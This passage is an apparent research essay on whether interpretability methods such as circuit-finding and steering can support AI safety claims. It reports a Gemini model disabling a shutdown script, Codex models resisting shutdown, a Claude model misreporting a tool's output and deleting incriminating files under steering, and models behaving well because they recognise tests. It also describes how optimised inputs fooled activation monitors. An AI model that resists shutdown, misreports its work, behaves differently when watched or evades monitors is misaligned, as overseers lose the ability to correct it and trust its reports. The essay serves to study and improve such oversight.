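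The test should produce a specific change, because many interventions can simply disrupt an answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, patching neurons on two-step questions such as the one about *The Lion King* lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the intermediate answer's logit by 4.1. The two changes together are better evidence that the neurons carry relevant information than a drop in the right answer's logit alone.

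Given the dispute over illusions, the researcher should also check that A is active on unmodified tests and affects the answer there, since patching might create the mechanism it seems to reveal.

### Removing a behaviour

To remove a behaviour, researchers have to disable every circuit that can produce it. If they ablate only A, the model still refuses ordinary tests because B detects them, and its behaviour changes only on genuine requests that contain a stock phrase. Researchers might conclude that A does nothing if they check only ordinary tests, or that they have removed the behaviour if they check only genuine requests with a stock phrase.

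Backup components and parallel circuits create the same difficulty. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several circuits produce the answer in parallel as the model reasons step by step.

Researchers may not need to list every circuit if all of them pass through one later component. If circuits A and B both send their results to that component, ablating it would block both. But researchers would need evidence that no route bypasses the component, and ablating it might also stop refusals unrelated to tests.

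Changing a single answer is much easier than removing a behaviour, and may not require finding the right circuit. Makelov and colleagues explain why the editing method ROME can change a fact by altering a layer that doesn't store it. The edit can create a new pathway, much like patching the misleading direction. This is acceptable if the goal is only to change the answer, but a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Earlier studies also found that such edits often fail to update related facts.

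### Claiming that a mechanism is absent

The hardest claim to support is that the model has no way to detect tests, because this requires ruling out every possible circuit for detecting them. Failing to find such a circuit is weak evidence unless the search would probably have found one if it existed. Normal behaviour on a set of prompts is also weak evidence, since the pathways Liu and Chen planted changed none of the models' decisions on the prompts they used.

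In principle, a test of completeness could rule out other circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest available measure of whether a circuit follows the model's algorithm, but notes that it is computationally intractable.

Researchers can more realistically aim to show that the model lacks particular kinds of test detectors. They could plant detectors of those kinds in copies of the model and measure how many their search finds. If the search finds nearly all of them but nothing in the original, the original probably has no detector of those kinds. This would be little evidence against a detector that works very differently.

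### Explaining a model's reasons

Explaining why the model refused requires rival circuits to implement the same algorithm, but not to use the same components. If A and B both detected stock phrases, "the model recognised the wording of a test" would be correct whichever circuit a researcher found. But they detect different things, so that explanation is incomplete for an ordinary test and wrong for a reworded one.

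Better experiments can settle some of these cases, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for its two-pathway network. Suppose a researcher switches on A during a genuine request. The full model refuses, but an explanation that contains only B implies it will comply. Switching on B rules out an explanation that contains only A, so only the explanation with both pathways matches both results. This works because the researcher knows which pathways to switch on. In a large model, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

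*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts who make different reasonable choices would at least give similar accounts. The European Union's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the type of ablation and the measure of performance, for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed program to describe each circuit by its size and by whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

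The descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common description was of a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a small circuit mainly in the late layers (28.5%). The small circuit could be the last part of the large one, though Mahale treats the two descriptions as contradictory. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the description, the descriptions differed in 27.1% of pairs.

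That is still too much disagreement for an official record of where a behaviour comes from. But the descriptions don't include any steps of the computation, so the study can't show how often analysts would disagree about the model's reasons. It also covers only one task in one small model.

### Transparency and predictability

A circuit can be easy to understand and still predict badly. Circuit A has a clear explanation but makes the wrong prediction on every reworded test. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits had the same problem.

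A good predictor can also be impossible to understand. A second network trained on the model's activations might correctly predict refusals on all four kinds of prompt without showing why the model refuses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to those of an oracle, which people can trust only because of its track record or what they know about how it was made. A circuit that is too large can have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so a correct explanation with hundreds of parts may give them little insight.

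Transparency can still help with prediction. Someone who knows that A detects stock phrases can guess that it will miss a test without them. The unreadable predictor provides no similar basis for guessing where it might fail. But transparency helps only if the explanation is right about the full model, and its clarity doesn't make that more likely.

### Rivals that disagree on unusual inputs

A serious objection to the pragmatic view is that circuits that agree on today's prompts may disagree on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety. A high average score gives little protection, because a circuit can score well overall and still fail on a particular kind of prompt. Circuit A, for example, is right on 99% of all prompts but on none of the reworded tests. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that a circuit that preserves performance on a whole task also does so on any subset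 of its prompts, to within the same tolerance.

Mahale's circuits suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two circuits on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Across pairs of circuits, it was 0.015. Many of the circuits were poor, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest, which were right about 95% of the time. Circuits with similar accuracy therefore made mostly unrelated mistakes.

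Having several circuits can also be useful, because researchers can look for inputs on which the circuits disagree and run the full model on those inputs. For A and B, a single reworded test would show that A is not the whole explanation. This is a good reason to keep searching after finding one circuit that works. However, the comparison covers only circuits that have already been found, and these may all share a mistake if they came from the same method.

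Some situations are also hard to test. A company can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause serious harm, and a model that detects tests may behave well in any simulation. Researchers could suppress its test detection to see what it would do otherwise. But if they knew only about circuit A, circuit B would still detect the test, and the model would refuse and look safe. Here, even predicting the model's behavior requires finding every circuit that detects tests.

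## Circuit evidence in alignment practice

Developers have begun to examine models' internals before release, and Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts. The evidence in these accounts is usually a direction in the model's activations and only occasionally a circuit.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios that gave it a tempting opportunity to do harm, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did no harm in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model, describes an attempt to find out how much this recognition affected the model's behaviour.

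The researchers used steering, which adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs:

new activation = *h* − *αv*

Here *h* is the normal activation, *v* is a direction that seems to represent "this is a test", and *α* sets the strength. The researchers tried 14 directions, subtracting one at a time at every token. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features like a transcoder, but reconstructs those activations rather than imitating a layer. One of these features responds to fake or suspicious content and had become more active on alignment tests during training. Each of the other four directions was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

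| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Highest rate of harmful actions with steering | Older model (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting opportunities | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | a few percent | over 40% |
| financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

To check whether disruption alone caused these effects, the researchers also subtracted ten random features at the same strength. This produced no harmful actions on the first set of scenarios, presumably in 1,000 runs, which is good evidence that the choice of feature matters. The evidence is weaker for the four prompt differences, because the researchers did not match their strength to that of the random features.

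In a second check, without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which were harmful, but only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

The direction *v* might also represent both "this is a test" and "this is wrong". Subtracting it would then weaken both, and the model could behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to ethics, but could not rule it out. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion, which could mean that steering had made it reason less well.

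Google DeepMind's interpretability team overstated the result when it later described the experiment as revealing that the model was misaligned about 8% of the time. The figure comes from the most effective direction on one set of scenarios, and most directions had smaller effects or none. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test just makes its ethical principles more salient.

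Discarding the responses that mention a test would have been simpler, but it would have left fewer than 20 of the 100 scenarios in the first set and none in the second. It would also have missed any recognition that the model didn't put into words. More realistic scenarios would be better still, but they are hard to write. Steering was therefore a reasonable choice, though it didn't identify a circuit, and the researchers left the mechanism to future work.

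### The same experiment on a newer model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment with four prompt differences. Its controls were better because they were also differences between prompts, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

Only one of the four directions had much effect. It came from contrasting an AI that is "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one that is simply having a conversation. Subtracting it made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions when another AI model probed it in long conversations. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero.

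This could mean the model will cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But Anthropic points out that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, the same suspicion would also help it resist misuse in real use.

It is also doubtful that steering removed the model's recognition of tests. The researchers checked with an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated written mentions of a test, but the oracle still often described the model as recognising one. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where disabling one of a model's two test-detecting circuits leaves the other active.

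However, the oracle's figures are probably too high. The researchers ran it on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions suggested a test. If each description independently had a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting a test, about 64% of responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would count even if the model had noticed nothing.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. The model mentioned tests so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

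### A circuit-level explanation of a false report

Anthropic's testers noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was lying.

Anthropic traced the response with an attribution graph and found two pathways. One attended to the tool's output and promoted an answer ending in 92. The other attended to an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, and promoted one ending in 91. The second pathway had the stronger effect, so the model gave the answer ending in 91. Anthropic concludes that the false report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

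Two other methods, however, suggest that the model registered that its report was false once it had given the answer. On the token after "491", the oracle described a model about to finish a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?"

Those checks concern what happened after the answer. The pathways have less support, because the researchers report no experiment that suppressed the feature for 91 to see whether the model would then report 492. The doubts about graphs built on transcoders may also apply here, although this graph at least includes an intermediate result. Finding a benign pathway also doesn't show that no other pathway contributed.

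A simpler experiment could have tested the main claim by giving the model problems that it can't solve before calling the tool. If the model misreports the tool's output because it has already worked out the answer, it should stop doing so on these problems. The graph was still useful because it suggested what to vary.

### When simpler methods are enough

Google DeepMind's team investigated a similar question about Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining the model's internals. Gemini was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

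This supports the explanation about as well as the attribution graph supports the one for Opus 4.6, with much less effort. The explanation may not carry over to other models, though. Researchers at Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

A model's written reasoning is less useful when it omits important information. An outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports in *Section 4a* that representations of concealment and rule-breaking were often active during forbidden actions, even when the model's reasoning showed no sign of either. *Section 4b* reports that, in experiments on reckless actions, steering with directions associated with calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions associated with frustration or caution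 had the opposite effect. The researchers found the same pattern in unsteered transcripts just before destructive actions, which is evidence that steering hadn't created it.

These assessments also rely heavily on one family of models. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an outside review, criticizes the evaluation for consisting mostly of Claude evaluating Claude. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about a later model, because agreement among related models may only reflect shared assumptions. The concern also applies to the oracle, since Claude Opus 4.6 produced the activations, a version of the same model described them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the descriptions.

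### The case against explaining models by their parts

Few of these results needed a circuit, and some researchers think looking for circuits is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. They think AI researchers shouldn't expect to predict a model's behaviour by following neurons, just as meteorologists don't predict storms by following molecules.

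Their main argument is that a large model can't be compressed into a short explanation without leaving things out. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far simpler model should have been able to do it. The explanation will leave out the unusual cases, where much of the risk lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, concluding that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". DeepMind researchers spent months finding a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the circuit's components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

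The compression argument is strongest against explaining a whole model. A circuit has to explain only one behaviour, which may be much simpler. But the point about unusual cases still applies to circuits. The indirect object circuit failed to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes until researchers more than tripled its size. So a circuit can sometimes explain unusual cases, but the explanation grows quickly.

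The claim about returns is too strong. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists improvements that came from studying models' internals, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better alternatives to the transformer that drew on the discovery of induction heads. But these examples are mostly about making models more capable, so they don't show much benefit to safety.

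The work on Sonnet 4.5 came later and is a better example of a safety benefit. But it used steering, which is a form of representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Representation engineering studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. The experiment is a good argument for looking inside models, but it does little to justify the search for circuits.

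### Working on proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now starts with a safety goal and chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that should show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

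The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. For much of 2024, the researchers had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features, but they couldn't tell from better scores whether the autoencoders were useful. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

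The team also noticed that the field's practical successes had come from partial understanding, while complete understanding still seemed far away. They suspect that networks contain some readable structure, which drives much of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that nobody has made much progress on. They think reverse-engineering should continue, but with fewer people working on it.

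A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. In one study that the team praises, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

The obvious danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss real deception.

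Steering against test recognition carries the same risk. If researchers try many directions and keep the ones that most increase harmful behaviour, they could select directions that weaken the model's ethics, whether or not those directions affect its recognition of tests. Random controls wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to affect ethics. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers adjusted the strength of steering partly to get the largest visible effects, so a mild version of this could have happened. Researchers could check for it by applying the same directions to requests that the model has no reason to think are tests. If its behaviour worsened just as much there, the directions would be doing something other than suppressing test recognition.

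The team acknowledges that a proxy could fail and advises researchers to keep looking for ways this could happen. Critics reply that this is a good habit but doesn't tell anyone when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Others object that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have named a proxy task in advance. The team accepts that this may be true and wants part of the field to keep doing research driven by curiosity.

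### The case for full reverse-engineering

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A real debugger immediately shows a programmer which assumptions were wrong. Understanding the mechanism would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be well-intentioned or only pretending to be.

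His second argument is that researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it will stop working. This matters because the most dangerous models may be very different from today's.

Gao also disputes that the ambitious approach lacks measurable goals, since researchers can check whether a circuit still works under increasingly strict ablations. He sees progress in the sparse models' circuits, which are far smaller than the indirect object circuit. But he concedes that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new, expensive models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones. His next target is a readable model on the level of GPT-1, the first GPT model, which OpenAI released in 2018.

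According to Gao, every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He reasonably takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to measure progress. It also means that any circuit used in an alignment assessment today will not have passed those tests.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that his goal is achievable. The commenter argues that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which requires knowing the whole model. Gao's approach would have to solve this problem of proving that a mechanism is absent to deliver what he hopes for. If the aim is only a well-supported answer, the commenter sees little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one.

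Another commenter gives a better reason to keep both programmes. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour, the behaviour may continue in a form the detector misses. Understanding the model more deeply might let them correct the cause instead. Nobody has shown that it would, but simple detectors are unlikely to offer this benefit.

### Do mechanisms stay the same?

Gao's hope for lasting knowledge depends on the mechanisms persisting. Critics of mechanism-based safety claims argue that these claims assume both that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to keep finding it, and that facts about this structure are a reliable guide to how the system will behave in new situations. Either assumption could fail on its own. For example, researchers might find the same circuit in every new model and still be wrong about what it does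 on unusual inputs.

**Retraining.** Anthropic's tools still worked fairly well after the models were trained further. The researchers trained each sparse autoencoder on one version of a model and found that it reconstructed the activations of other versions about as accurately. The oracle, trained on an early version of Opus 4.6, also gave relevant descriptions of later ones. But the findings changed between versions. The earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive to steering than the final one, so a steering result from partway through training would not have held for the model Anthropic released.

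Monitors that read a model's activations are less reliable when someone deliberately tries to evade them. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues optimised inputs that made a model behave harmfully while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. Each time they retrained the monitor to catch these inputs, they found new ones that escaped it, over more than 70 rounds. The experiment changed the inputs and not the model's weights, but it shows that many different activations can accompany the same behaviour. Training a model against a monitor might exploit the same flexibility.

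**New and larger models.** The two steering experiments allow a rare comparison of similar directions in different models. In Sonnet 4.5, the direction contrasting fictional and real scenarios was one of the most effective in simulated conversations. In Opus 4.6, a direction from the same pair of prompts had little effect. Steering strength and other details of the method also differed, so the models may be more alike than these results suggest. Even so, a developer can't assume that a direction that worked on one model will work on the next.

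A feature missing from a small sparse autoencoder may still exist in the model, because larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error term. Backup mechanisms also occur in larger models. McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, trained without dropout, typically made up for about 70% of the effect of a removed layer. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as the cause in GPT-2 small, can't be the only cause.

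**New architectures.** Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no explicit attention heads and instead updates a running state as it processes text. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that its computation is equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to adapt the transformer tools to make use of this. Earlier work can therefore remain useful after a change of architecture, though adapting it may take time. A more radical change could be much more disruptive. Software built around a model can also make tools less effective. For example, if an agent keeps its plans in an external file, a detector trained on the model's activations may miss them.

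The first assumption matters less if researchers can easily repeat the analysis on every new model. The method then has to keep working, but the circuit or direction it finds can change from model to model. Steering is much easier to repeat than analyzing a circuit that takes a day or a month to understand.

Repeating the analysis doesn't remove the second assumption. Anthropic writes that understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests, "even perfectly", would not be enough to give confidence about the real world. A commenter on Gao's essay asks whether researchers might find a correct explanation for each small region of inputs but none that covers them all. The circuits that work on one variant of a task but fail on another suggest that this could happen. A safety claim would then hold only for the regions examined.

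### Changes during 2026

Practice has changed more than the arguments have. In its report on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic left circuit-finding to future research, but by February 2026 it was using attribution graphs on selected transcripts. It has also moved towards tools that answer in natural language, such as the oracle. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, suggests querying and editing models in natural language too, because many sparse autoencoder features are hard to interpret or act on. It warns that a model's own explanations are unreliable, so researchers would still need to check them against the mechanism.

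Cammarata, who argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main function, is more optimistic about explaining models by their parts than DeepMind's team or Hendrycks and Hiscott. The finding that larger models need many more neurons for each prediction is a reason for caution, because a model can combine too many neurons for anyone to follow even if each one is interpretable.

Internal analysis has not made developers steadily more confident. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its models' behavior in recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.
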